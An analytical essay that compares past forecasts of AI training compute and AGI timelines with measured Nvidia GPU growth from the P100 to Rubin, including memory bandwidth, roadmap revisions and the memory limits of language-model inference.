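The dates depend little on the exact ceilings. Costs rise tenfold in little more than a year, so a ceiling that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only that much. A company willing to pay only $1 billion would have had to leave the trend by about the end of 2020. Chips that cut costs by a further factor of 1,000 would add only three or four years, which gave Carey his outer limit of about ten years. He described all these dates as upper bounds, since the trend could end much sooner if AI research turned out not to be worth the money.

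He called Brockman's forecast "bold". By the same arithmetic, five more years of the trend would have meant a single experiment costing between $80 billion and $550 billion at the price trends Carey used. Keeping the cost to $20 billion would have required computation per dollar to improve 72-fold in five years, or about 2.4-fold a year. That rate is within the range Bergal later estimated for the years after 2016, so the forecast wasn't absurd, but it required the new chips to be very good and a company to spend an entire research budget on one model.

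### Which brain milestones the trend would pass

Carey also compared the trend with several amounts of computation that might be enough for AGI. He used AI Impacts' collection of estimates of the brain's computing power, which had a median of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and started from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

| Milestone | Petaflop/s-days | When the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 years of a brain at 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s (lowest estimate) | 200 | Already passed |
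| 18 years at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (median) | 7 million | End of 2021 |
| 285 years at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 100 million | Early 2023 |
| 18 years at 10²⁵ FLOP/s (a simulation of the brain's metabolism) | 7 × 10¹³ | After the trend must end |
| The evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10³¹ | Not for many decades |

The 18 years represent a human childhood, and the 285 years allow for machines that learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to surpass the best humans, and a person who took an hour over each would need 285 years to play them. Carey guessed that AGI would arrive before training compute reached the evolutionary figure, and that it could arrive before or after compute reached the 285-year one.

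The childhood milestone assumes, among other things, that the machine learns as efficiently as a person, starts with similar built-in knowledge and receives similar data. Carey stated these assumptions, but they mean the milestone covers only the part of the problem that money can solve. Even within that part, the lowest and highest childhood figures differ by a factor of more than 10¹¹. With the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith later thought was probably enough, the childhood figure would be only about 6,600 petaflop/s-days, less than four times the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero.

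Another objection is that 18 years of computation leaves out the search for a design, and evolution took a very long time to find the structure of a newborn's brain. Carey expected human researchers to supply the design using almost no computation. They sometimes do, as with the transformer, but Google's automated search trained 12,800 networks to find a good one, and Cannell had allowed for a million full tests of an AGI design.

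Carey also offered a simpler check, which was to ask whether the trend would lead to AGI if it continued for six more years, about the time between AlexNet and his article. Anyone who thinks that AGI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect AGI after mid-2024. This method avoids guessing the brain's computing power, but it relies instead on an impression of how far apart two very different programs are.

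### Garfinkel's reversal

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, thought that people were drawing the wrong conclusion from the curve. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, he argued that if people had underestimated how fast computation was growing, they had overestimated both how much progress each increase produced and how long that progress could last, since growth that depends on ever larger budgets has to slow down.

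Suppose that AI ability improves by the same amount with every tenfold rise in computation. Someone who assumed that computation doubled every 18 months would have attributed the progress between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero to a 12-fold rise, or 1.1 powers of ten. The actual rise was 5.5 powers of ten, so each tenfold rise had produced only a fifth as much progress as this person believed. If growth then fell back to the 18-month rate, the next five years would produce roughly a fifth of the progress of the previous five.

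Garfinkel thought this should be the default reading because people apply it almost everywhere else. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but discover new drugs at the same rate, people treat the spending as a bad sign. He also noted that OpenAI's data covers only the richest projects. If progress depends on how much computation a typical good researcher has, the curve is weak evidence about the future either way.

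He set out the best reply to his own argument in a note. It starts from an estimate of how much computation a human brain uses, one that doesn't rely on recent AI progress. If that much computation will be available before the trend ends, and if having it is nearly enough to train a system with most human abilities, then poor returns so far don't matter, because a large change could still come when that amount is reached.

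*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 post that responds to both Carey and Garfinkel, develops this reply. It estimates the human brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and places systems like DeepMind's AlphaZero at about the level of a blackbird, with roughly a hundredth of that. Nobody should expect a machine on the scale of a bird to have human abilities, so its modest abilities are weak evidence about what larger machines could do. With that estimate for the brain, the trend would pass both the 18-year and the 285-year milestones within about two years.

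A reader pointed out in the comments that the two sides measure the distance to AGI differently. People who judge it by what AI systems can do should lengthen their forecasts when they learn how much computation those abilities took, while people who judge it by the computation still needed to match a brain should shorten theirs. The post's author accepted that Garfinkel would be right if a known level of measured ability corresponded to AGI, but doubted that anyone could define such a level.

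The threshold reply depends on its last step, the claim that brain-scale computation is nearly enough, and OpenAI's data doesn't bear on that claim. *On AI and Compute* itself predicts that researchers will have to wait for better algorithms after the milestones. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all the steps convincing together. Even if someone did, he wrote, the curve would only bring the threshold forward, for example from ten years away to five. He was right that the chart alone gives no reason to expect AGI soon.

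His own prediction of slower progress, though, also depends on nothing else speeding up when computation slows down. Bergal expected the growth of computation to slow, but she was not sure AI progress would slow much, because better algorithms might make up the difference.

### Turchin's extrapolation from size to ability

Alexey Turchin, a researcher in Moscow who studies risks to human survival, drew a more alarming conclusion in 2018. In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, he looked for the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI rather than the most likely one, as an engineer wants to know the earliest time a bridge might collapse. He cited OpenAI's curve and quoted Sutskever's remark from November 2018 that near-term AGI was "a serious possibility".

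He extrapolated from the parameter counts of the largest networks, treating parameters as roughly equivalent to synapses. A Google network had one billion parameters in 2012 and another had 130 billion in 2016, which he described as 100-fold growth in five years. The brain has 100 to 500 trillion synapses, so he expected a network of that size around 2024.

That date is sensitive to the growth rate. A 100-fold rise in five years is a doubling every nine months, but elsewhere in the paper Turchin describes the main measures of neural networks as doubling every year. At that slower rate, a 130-billion-parameter network of 2016 would reach 100 trillion parameters in 2026 and 500 trillion in 2028. The two networks are also a poor basis for a trend, because the later one used only a small part of its parameters for each word, so size rose much faster than computation. Turchin made a similar projection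 from IBM's brain-like chips, which went from 256 artificial neurons to 64 million in six years and would match the brain's 100 billion by 2021. But that figure is the number of neurons the hardware can run, whether or not they have been trained to do anything.

He inferred ability from size partly by comparison with animals, whose performance tends to rise with the size of the cortex. His own figures include an exception, since he gives humans 21 billion cortical neurons and one species of whale 37 billion. He also cited experiments in which translation improved with the logarithm of network size. These are better evidence because they concern artificial networks, but they support a different conclusion, since a logarithmic curve has no threshold at 100 trillion parameters. Going from 130 billion to 100 trillion parameters is an increase of 2.9 powers of ten, so the improvement should be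 a little under three times that from a single tenfold increase. Whether that is enough for AGI depends on how far the 2016 network was from human ability, which the parameter count doesn't measure.

Turchin partly acknowledged the problem. By his lowest estimate, $2 million already bought enough hardware to match a brain, and he concluded that the remaining wait depended mainly on algorithms. If so, the date when networks reach the brain's size matters much less. His extrapolation of machine translation scores was sounder because the scores measure an ability directly, although only one ability. They had risen from 37 to 41 points on a standard scale between 2014 and 2017, and he put professional translators at 50, which the trend would reach in about 2023.

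### The predictions side by side

The authors wrote about different quantities, but most of their views imply something that a reader could later check:

| Source | Prediction | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | The largest training run grows about 145,000-fold, to around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Mid-2023 |
| Carey | Companies can no longer keep up with the 2018 growth rate, unless chips become much cheaper | End of 2022 |
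| Garfinkel | Growth in computation slows, and AI progress disappoints | Within about ten years |
| Turchin | A network has 100 trillion parameters, and dangerous AI is already a real possibility | About 2024 |
| *On AI and Compute* | A project uses as much computation as 18 years of a human brain, about 10²⁵ FLOP | March 2024 |
| Bergal | Higher spending alone can no longer sustain 11.5-fold growth a year | 2022 |

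Growth did slow, to about fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI. This is less than half the rate that Brockman expected to continue, and it allows a test of Garfinkel's view. If AI progress slowed along with the growth in computation, he was right to treat the curve as a warning. If progress kept its pace, either better algorithms made up the difference or each increase in computation contributed more to progress than he thought.

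## How GPU arithmetic, memory and bandwidth grew from 2016 to 2026

Rubin, Nvidia's leading datacenter GPU in 2026, does 16-bit arithmetic about 190 times as fast as the P100, its 2016 counterpart. It has 26 times the memory bandwidth and 18 times the memory. Arithmetic speed and bandwidth both grew faster than McCalpin's 2016 rates, but much of the gain in arithmetic came from changes that designers can make only once or twice.

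### From the P100 to Rubin

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of FLOP/s, mostly from Nvidia's specifications. They are for dense data unless marked.

| GPU | Year | 16-bit speed | Lowest floating-point precision | Speed at that precision | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, GB per second | Power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 16-bit | 21 | 16 | 732 | 300 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16-bit | 125 | 16 | 900 | 300 |
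| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 16-bit | 312 | 80 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 8-bit | 1,980 | 80 | 3,350 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4-bit | 9,000 | 192 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4-bit | 14,000 | 270 | 8,000 | 1,100 |
| Rubin | 2026 | About 4,000 | 4-bit | 35,000 (sparse: 50,000) | 288 | 19,200 | Under 2,500 |

Rubin's 16-bit speed can be estimated at about 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, assuming that Rubin, like the H100, is twice as fast at 16 bits as in TF32, a format that tensor cores use in place of FP32. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* lists its TF32 speed as 2,000 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for running trained models at 4 bits, but that figure is for sparse data, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

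The power figure for Rubin is an upper limit because it includes each GPU's share of the power for the other processors, the network and the cooling. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Nvidia rated a 100-megawatt site at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 4-bit inference, ServeTheHome reports. At 50,000 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, that is 40,000 GPUs, or 2,500 watts each.

Growth was uneven. Speed at 16 bits rose sixfold in one year, when the V100 introduced tensor cores, and then 32-fold over the next nine years, doubling every 1.8 years. Counting from the P100 instead gives a doubling time of 1.3 years. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 improved on the B200 in 4-bit speed and memory, but not in 16-bit speed.

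### Two studies with different growth rates

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth curves to 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025, and separately to the fastest one of each year. Epoch AI's 2023 report covered 47 chips from several makers that researchers had used in machine learning since 2010. Their doubling times, in years, are:

| Measure | All Nvidia datacenter GPUs | Fastest Nvidia GPU of each year | Epoch AI's 47 chips |
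|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 | 1.32 | Too few chips to fit |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 | About 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Memory capacity | 3.29 | 2.66 | 4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 2.68 | 4.1 |

Most of the disagreement about arithmetic comes from tensor cores. Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.3 years is for FP32 on a chip's general-purpose circuits, and Epoch AI treats the gain from tensor cores as separate. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the tensor-core figure as soon as a chip has one, arguing that adding one kind of circuit leaves less room on the chip for the other. Their 16-bit series begins with FP32 figures, because Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so its growth also includes the gain from switching formats.

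A rough calculation suggests that the speed advantage of 16-bit tensor cores over ordinary FP32 explains nearly all of the gap between the two growth rates. Over 18 years, the 16-bit growth rate for all datacenter GPUs gives a 6,100-fold rise, about 27 times the 230-fold rise from Epoch AI's FP32 growth rate. On the H100, 16-bit tensor cores are about 15 times as fast as ordinary FP32. That leaves less than a factor of two for everything else, including Epoch AI's wider choice of chips.

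Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate better describes what buyers of AI hardware received. But extrapolating it requires assuming that Nvidia will keep finding changes as large as tensor cores. Epoch AI's rate doesn't require that assumption, so it is the more cautious one to extrapolate.

The memory estimates conflict much less. Epoch AI's confidence intervals for doubling times are 3 to 6 years for capacity and 3 to 5 years for bandwidth, which include the rates for all Nvidia datacenter GPUs. Its data also stop before the B200, which had 2.4 times the H100's capacity and bandwidth. In the larger dataset, chips with cheaper graphics memory lower the averages. Among only the GPUs with HBM, capacity grew 31.8% a year and bandwidth 26.8%, compared with 23.4% and 22.6% among all GPUs in the dataset.

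Both studies use peak speeds. Nvidia calculates these at a "boost" clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot, so they are a poor guide to how fast a long training run goes.

### Where the extra arithmetic came from

A chip can do more arithmetic if it is larger, has smaller transistors or gets more useful work from each transistor. It can also do more operations by using fewer bits for each one.

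The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors, by Nvidia's count, on a single piece of silicon (a "die") of 610 square millimetres. Rubin has 336 billion on two dies, each roughly 800 square millimetres, which is about the largest area a chip factory can print in one exposure. The following factors multiply to give the total.

| Change from the P100 to Rubin | Approximate gain |
|---|---|
| More silicon | 2.6-fold |
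| More transistors per square millimetre | 8.4-fold |
| More 16-bit arithmetic per transistor, mainly through tensor cores | 8.7-fold |
| Total at 16 bits | 190-fold |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 8.8-fold |
| Sparse data | 1.4-fold |
| Total at 4 bits, sparse | 2,400-fold |

Tensor cores raise the output of each transistor because they do more work per instruction. An ordinary GPU core does one multiply-add per clock cycle, and the circuits that fetch and schedule the instruction also take up space and power. The first tensor core did 64 multiply-adds per cycle, so there was much less overhead per multiply-add. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit 16-bit circuits and tensor cores together with a roughly tenfold gain.

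Going from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic normally makes a chip about four times as fast. On Rubin the gain is nearly ninefold, because Nvidia gave a larger share of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia had already made this shift with the B300, whose 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed instead of the usual two.

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top GPUs has fallen since the H100. In 2025, AMD's best chip was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 at 64 bits, though only 12% faster at 16 bits. Nvidia decided that the chip space was better used for AI customers, although no physical limit forced it to reduce 64-bit speed.

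Most of the speedup from the H100 to the B200 came from putting two large dies in one package. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, but the H100 has only one die, so each B200 die is only about 14% faster than an H100.

The table does not list power as a separate factor because power lets all these circuits run at once. From the P100 to the B300, 16-bit speed rose 107-fold and power 3.7-fold, so speed per watt rose 29-fold. An ordinary plug-in card can take only about 300 watts without special cabling, which is one reason Nvidia's fastest GPUs now come in custom servers and racks.

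### Huang's law

In 2018, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years. Commentators turned this into a law that GPU performance more than doubles every two years. That law has held for AI arithmetic. Even excluding the jump to tensor cores, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.8 years.

The later version, a thousandfold increase in eight years, holds only if each chip's speed is counted at its lowest precision. Counting Rubin the same way gives an increase of about 2,600-fold in ten years, starting from Huang's figure of 19 trillion FLOP/s (the speed of a slower version of the P100). At that rate, speed doubles every 0.9 years, compared with every 1.3 years at 16 bits.

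The size of Huang's gain depends on the task. Running a finished model in 4-bit numbers does give faster answers, but training often uses higher precision because coarse values can make the resulting model less accurate. Many programs also cannot use sparse data.

A more serious problem with using the thousandfold figure as a forecast is that it assumes precision will keep falling. Del Sozzo and colleagues call that implausible. Nvidia went from 16 bits to 4 in eight years, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. The highest growth rate Del Sozzo's team found was 73% a year, for 16-bit speed with sparse data, whereas Huang's figures imply 138%.

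### How the earlier projections did

McCalpin's rates of 2016 were for ordinary server processors and supercomputers, but they are the closest thing to a component-by-component forecast from that time.

| Quantity | McCalpin's annual rate | Rise in ten years at that rate | P100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50–60% | 58- to 110-fold | 190-fold (16-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 7.9-fold | 26-fold |
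| Bandwidth between chips | 20% | 6.2-fold | 19-fold (NVLink) |
| Arithmetic divided by memory bandwidth | 14.2% | 3.8-fold | 7.2-fold (16-bit) |

The NVLink row uses figures from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, which gives 160 GB per second for the P100 and 3,000 for Rubin.

This comparison makes McCalpin look more pessimistic than he was, because it uses only Nvidia's most expensive chips. Across all of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, bandwidth grew 22.6% a year, almost exactly his 23%. His arithmetic rate was also for the 64-bit arithmetic that supercomputers use. In Nvidia's top GPUs, 64-bit speed grew 41.2% a year before it began to fall, so his rate overestimated 64-bit growth, even though it was too low for the arithmetic that AI needs.

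The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth widened, but at 16 bits most of the widening happened in 2017. The P100 could do 29 FLOP for each byte it fetched, the V100 could do 139, and Rubin can do about 208. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed grew 32-fold and bandwidth grew 21-fold. Lower precision has widened the gap much more, to about 1,800 FLOP per byte for Rubin's dense 4-bit arithmetic, although each byte holds more numbers at that precision.

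Dettmers predicted network bandwidth well. He expected it to double about every three years from 12.5 GB per second in 2015. Each Rubin GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks has a network connection of about 225 GB per second in each direction, so bandwidth rose 18-fold in eleven years, doubling every 2.6 years.

Koomey and Naffziger reported that energy efficiency had slowed to doubling every 2.6 years, but this slowdown didn't show up directly in AI chips. In Nvidia's top GPUs, 16-bit speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years, the same rate as the original Koomey's law. FP32 speed per watt, without tensor cores, doubled only every 3.0 years in Epoch AI's data. The underlying slowdown was real, but specialised circuits and lower-precision number formats more than made up for it.

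Sutskever's forecast of tenfold growth a year was far too high for individual chips. Over five years, it implies a 100,000-fold rise, while the measured 16-bit rate for top GPUs gives 14-fold. A more generous test compares the P100, the best GPU widely available when he wrote in July 2017, with the H100 of 2022. The gain is 47-fold at 16 bits, or about 190-fold using the H100's speed for sparse 8-bit arithmetic instead. Even then, the forecast is too high by a factor of about 500.

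He may have meant whole systems, since he wrote of "deep learning hardware". But he expected the gain to come from new chips designed for highly parallel work, which better fits a forecast about chips. Nvidia also claims a gain for its whole platform, with its Vera Rubin computers having 40 million times more compute than ten years earlier, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*.

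That is 5.8-fold a year, or about 6,300-fold in five years, well short of Sutskever's figure. Improvement in a single chip accounts for a factor of at most 2,400 in the 40 million. The remaining factor of about 17,000 must come from connecting more chips or from counting something other than peak speed. A buyer with enough money can make a system almost any multiple faster, so forecasting system speed largely means forecasting spending.

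### Why Rubin lost some of its bandwidth

At its 2025 developer conference, Nvidia set a memory bandwidth target of 13,000 GB per second for Rubin. It raised the target to 20,500 in September 2025 and to 22,000 in January 2026. Between 1 and 11 September 2026, it lowered the figure on its product page to 19,200, a cut of about 13%, without announcing the change. Reporters worked out the dates from archived copies of the page. Nvidia also cut NVLink bandwidth from 3,600 to 3,000 GB per second but left the main arithmetic figures unchanged.

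The bandwidth of HBM depends on the number of memory stacks, the number of data connections on each and the speed of each connection. Rubin has eight stacks of HBM4, the 2026 version, with 2,048 connections per stack:

8 × 2,048 × 9.375 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 19,200 GB per second

The industry standard for HBM4 requires only 8 gigabits per second for each connection, which would give Rubin about 16,400 GB per second. To reach its target of 22,000 GB per second, Nvidia was asking its suppliers for about 10.7 gigabits per second for each connection, a third more than the standard. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, attributes this to competition from AMD. The firm had already heard that memory makers were struggling, and expected the first Rubin chips to reach about 20,000 GB per second.

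That forecast is the best evidence that memory supply caused the cut, because SemiAnalysis made it before Nvidia changed the page. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumor*, an analyst also passed on a rumour in February that Nvidia would lower its requirement to get enough chips. But Samsung began shipping HBM4 that month at 11.7 gigabits per second, faster than Nvidia needed. If both reports are right, at least one company could make memory that was fast enough, but suppliers had difficulty making enough of it.

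Hardwareluxx reports that NVLink signals became unreliable at the planned frequency of 56 gigahertz, so Nvidia reduced it to 47. A slower signal places fewer demands on the chip, connectors and cables. This explanation comes from an outside analyst, and Nvidia has given no reason for either change.

The reduction was larger for Nvidia's standard eight-GPU server, whose total memory bandwidth fell by 26%, from 176,000 to 130,000 GB per second, and whose memory fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes. TechRadar suggests that Nvidia may have switched off one of the eight stacks on each GPU, as it did on the 80 GB H100, or used eight smaller ones. Seven stacks of 36 GB would give each GPU 252 GB and the server 2.02 terabytes, which fits the new figure but doesn't rule out eight smaller stacks.

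The revision makes little difference to the long trend. At 22,000 GB per second, bandwidth would have doubled every 2.0 years since the P100, compared with 2.1 at the revised figure. Even after the revision, Rubin has almost 50% more bandwidth than Nvidia planned at the 2025 conference. The revision is more useful as a reason to treat roadmaps with caution, since Pascal also fell short of what Nvidia promised in 2015. The P100 came out with 16 GB of memory instead of 32, and with 2.2 times the bandwidth of the fastest Maxwell datacenter GPU instead of three times.

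### Which gains can happen again

Ten years after his first estimate, Dettmers (2025) argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPUs had nearly reached their limits. In his view, recent generations improved through features that designers can add only once, such as tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory and 8-bit and 4-bit formats. He also thinks that moving data between memory and processor imposes a physical limit that better arithmetic cannot remove.

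He is clearly right about precision, which can't fall much further, but less clearly right about tensor cores. Adding them produced a one-time sixfold jump in 2017, but Nvidia got further gains by making them larger in later generations.

High-bandwidth memory doesn't fit his argument as well. In 2015 he had also expected stacked memory to be a one-time improvement. But bandwidth rose 26-fold from the first of these GPUs to Rubin, because the number of stacks doubled, the connections per stack doubled and each connection became about 6.6 times as fast. What looks like a one-time improvement can be the first of a series, which is a reason to be careful with any list of exhausted ideas.

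Bandwidth will probably grow somewhat further. AMD's MI455X reaches 23,300 GB per second with connections slightly slower than the HBM4 standard, because it has 12 stacks to Rubin's eight. Nvidia says a version of HBM it has designed will give up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than the next standard type, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth* explains that only companies building their own chips to work with Nvidia's can use it. Neither example shows that connections can get another 6.6 times faster.

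Smaller transistors have brought repeated gains for decades, so their limit matters more. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models what happens when transistors stop shrinking. Epoch AI tested 21 features of 1,948 GPUs and found that two, transistor size and the number of cores, explained almost all the differences in speed. It then extended both trends until each met a limit. In the model, transistors stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and after that designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors for each one.

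The median dates for those two limits are 2030 and 2033. The model predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 without tensor cores. Nvidia's L40 chip from 2022 already reached about 90 trillion, so the top of that range is only about 11 times faster.

AI chips mostly use tensor cores, which the model leaves out. If tensor cores kept the 15-fold advantage they have at 16 bits on the H100, the plateau would lie roughly between 1,500 and 15,000 trillion FLOP/s, a range Rubin has already entered. The model also leaves out chips with several layers of transistors, which could raise the plateau, and doesn't treat heat separately. It assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their past rate until they reach the limit. Slower shrinking would delay the plateau.

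The most obvious way around a limit on each die is to add more dies. Nvidia planned to do this again in Rubin Ultra, its 2027 chip. The version it showed in March 2026 had four compute dies and 1 terabyte of memory in each package (Shilov, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*). By the end of June, SemiAnalysis was reporting that Nvidia had cancelled that design because of manufacturing problems and would use a smaller one (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). SemiAnalysis put the new version's real-world performance at about half the original's.

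The suspected cause is that such a large package bends during manufacturing. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* explains that warping of a few thousandths of a millimetre can keep a die from touching all the connections beneath it. According to 龙's *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议*, the chip manufacturer TSMC is developing a method that builds packages on larger panels, but doesn't expect to use it in volume before the end of 2028. Some people in the industry accused SemiAnalysis of bias against Nvidia and of presenting old news, since reports of the problem had circulated in March. Their complaint is more about the firm's motives and timing than about whether the design changed.

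Other parts of the plan are also in doubt. SemiAnalysis said in July that the rack for Rubin Ultra would be delayed to 2028 because of problems with a large circuit board inside it (James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia responded, "Our roadmap is intact", but didn't say whether the rack was late. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* covered a report that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 or 256 GB of memory, less than the ordinary Rubin has.

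Even if engineers solve the packaging problem, adding dies differs from shrinking transistors because two dies need about twice the silicon of one and, unless each becomes more efficient, twice the power. Epoch AI likewise notes that larger chips can raise performance without improving performance per dollar. A four-die package would count as one fast GPU in a table like the one above, although its cost and power use would be closer to those of a small cluster.

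Nvidia now describes the whole datacenter, rather than the single chip, as the unit of computing, and it designed the Rubin platform's processors, network and cooling together (NVIDIA, 2026). This approach can increase how much work a site does, but that increase can't be used as a measure of how fast one GPU is.

Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI replied to Dettmers that software leaves much of the existing hardware idle, so AI can keep gaining even if chips improve slowly. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case, and the two debated it in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu is right, but the gain is limited because utilisation can't exceed 100%. At the 30–50% utilisation typical of large training runs, perfect software would make the same chips two to three times as productive. That equals two or three years of growth at the 1.8-year doubling time.

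## What happened as bandwidth fell behind arithmetic

Software can use a GPU's full arithmetic speed only if memory supplies data fast enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the number of 16-bit operations Nvidia's top GPUs could do per byte fetched from memory grew 30.2% a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 2.6 years. That is about twice the 14.2% a year in McCalpin's chart for servers, largely because tensor cores sped up arithmetic but not memory. For 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia neglected, the ratio grew only 7.3% a year.

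By the roofline rule, this ratio is the arithmetic intensity a program needs to keep the chip busy:

| GPU | Year | FLOP per byte needed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 29 |
| V100 | 2017 | 139 |
| A100 | 2020 | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 296 |
| B200 | 2024 | 281 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 208 |

The ratio of 16-bit arithmetic to memory bandwidth has fallen since the H100, because bandwidth rose 5.7-fold and arithmetic only fourfold. Bandwidth was therefore furthest behind 16-bit arithmetic around 2022. If the ratio had grown 30.2% a year from the P100 onward, it would have reached about 400 in 2026, nearly twice Rubin's.

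### Training and text generation

Training does a lot of arithmetic per byte because each GPU reads a weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that in a typical step of training Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, each GPU multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 matrix by a 6,144 × 2,048 one. With 16-bit numbers, that is about 1,370 FLOP per byte, nine times what an A100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

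When a model generates text, each new token depends on the one before it. For a single user (a batch of one), the GPU therefore has to read every weight again for each token, and it does only 1 FLOP per byte read. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) calls this phase decode and distinguishes it from prefill, in which the model processes the user's whole prompt at once. Arithmetic usually limits prefill, as it does training, while memory limits decode. Reasoning models make decode matter more because they generate long sequences of intermediate "thoughts" before they answer.

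### How fast one user can get an answer

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on a single GPU, for short texts, as

the greater of (bytes per weight × parameters / bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users / FLOP/s)

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits take up 140 GB. One Rubin GPU, reading at 19,200 GB per second, needs 7.3 milliseconds to read them for each token, so a single user gets at most 137 tokens per second. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 73 seconds. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.035 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle 99.5% of the time.

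If 208 people use the model at once, the GPU reads each weight only once per step and applies it to all 208. Each person still gets 137 tokens per second, and the total rises to about 28,500. Beyond 208 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, so each person's speed falls while the total stays the same. Cannell made this point in 2015 about running 100 copies of a network together.

Splitting the model over several GPUs lets them read different weights at the same time, but they have to exchange results several times per layer. Erdil adds a term for the delay from these exchanges, which grows with the square root of the number of GPUs. With 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and 1 microsecond per hop between GPUs, the example model runs fastest on eight Rubins, at about 480 tokens per second. That is 3.5 times the speed of one Rubin, but it uses 2.3 times as much GPU time per token.

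The same formula gives a maximum of about 240 tokens per second on H100s. Rubin has 5.7 times the H100's bandwidth, but the maximum only doubles, because faster memory does not shorten the delay between chips. Erdil checked his model against commercial services running Llama 3 70B, a model of this size. The fastest service on Nvidia hardware reached about 150 tokens per second, within a factor of two of his predicted limit.

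### The key-value cache

These figures leave out the text itself. A language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every earlier token in every layer. This key-value cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Suppose the example model stores 1,024 numbers per key and 1,024 per value in each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 0.33 MB. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs 2.6 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB. Once the weights are loaded, Rubin has 148 GB left for all its users' conversations.

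| Users at once | Tokens of text per user | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Share of peak arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very few | 137 | 137 | 0.5% |
| 208 | Very few | 137 | 28,500 | 100% |
| 56 | 8,000 | 67 | 3,750 | 13% |
| 3 | 128,000 | 72 | 217 | 0.8% |

Long texts lower throughput in two ways. They reduce the number of users who fit in memory, and they add to the cache that the GPU must read separately for each user, whereas it reads the weights once for the whole batch. With three users and very long texts, the GPU's arithmetic units are idle nearly as much as they were with one user.

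### "AI and Memory Wall"

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known statement of the general problem in *AI and Memory Wall*. They took the phrase "memory wall" from William Wulf and Sally McKee, who in 1995 imagined a processor that finds 80% of its data in a fast on-chip cache. If each fetch of the other 20% from main memory takes more than five cycles, memory sets the program's speed, however fast the arithmetic is.

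Gholami and colleagues fitted growth rates to about 20 years of server hardware:

| Quantity | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3.0-fold | 60,000-fold | 1.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6-fold | 100-fold | 2.9 years |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4-fold | 30-fold | 4.1 years |

Memory capacity fell behind model size even faster. Every two years between 2018 and 2022, the largest language models grew 410-fold, while the memory of a single GPU doubled.

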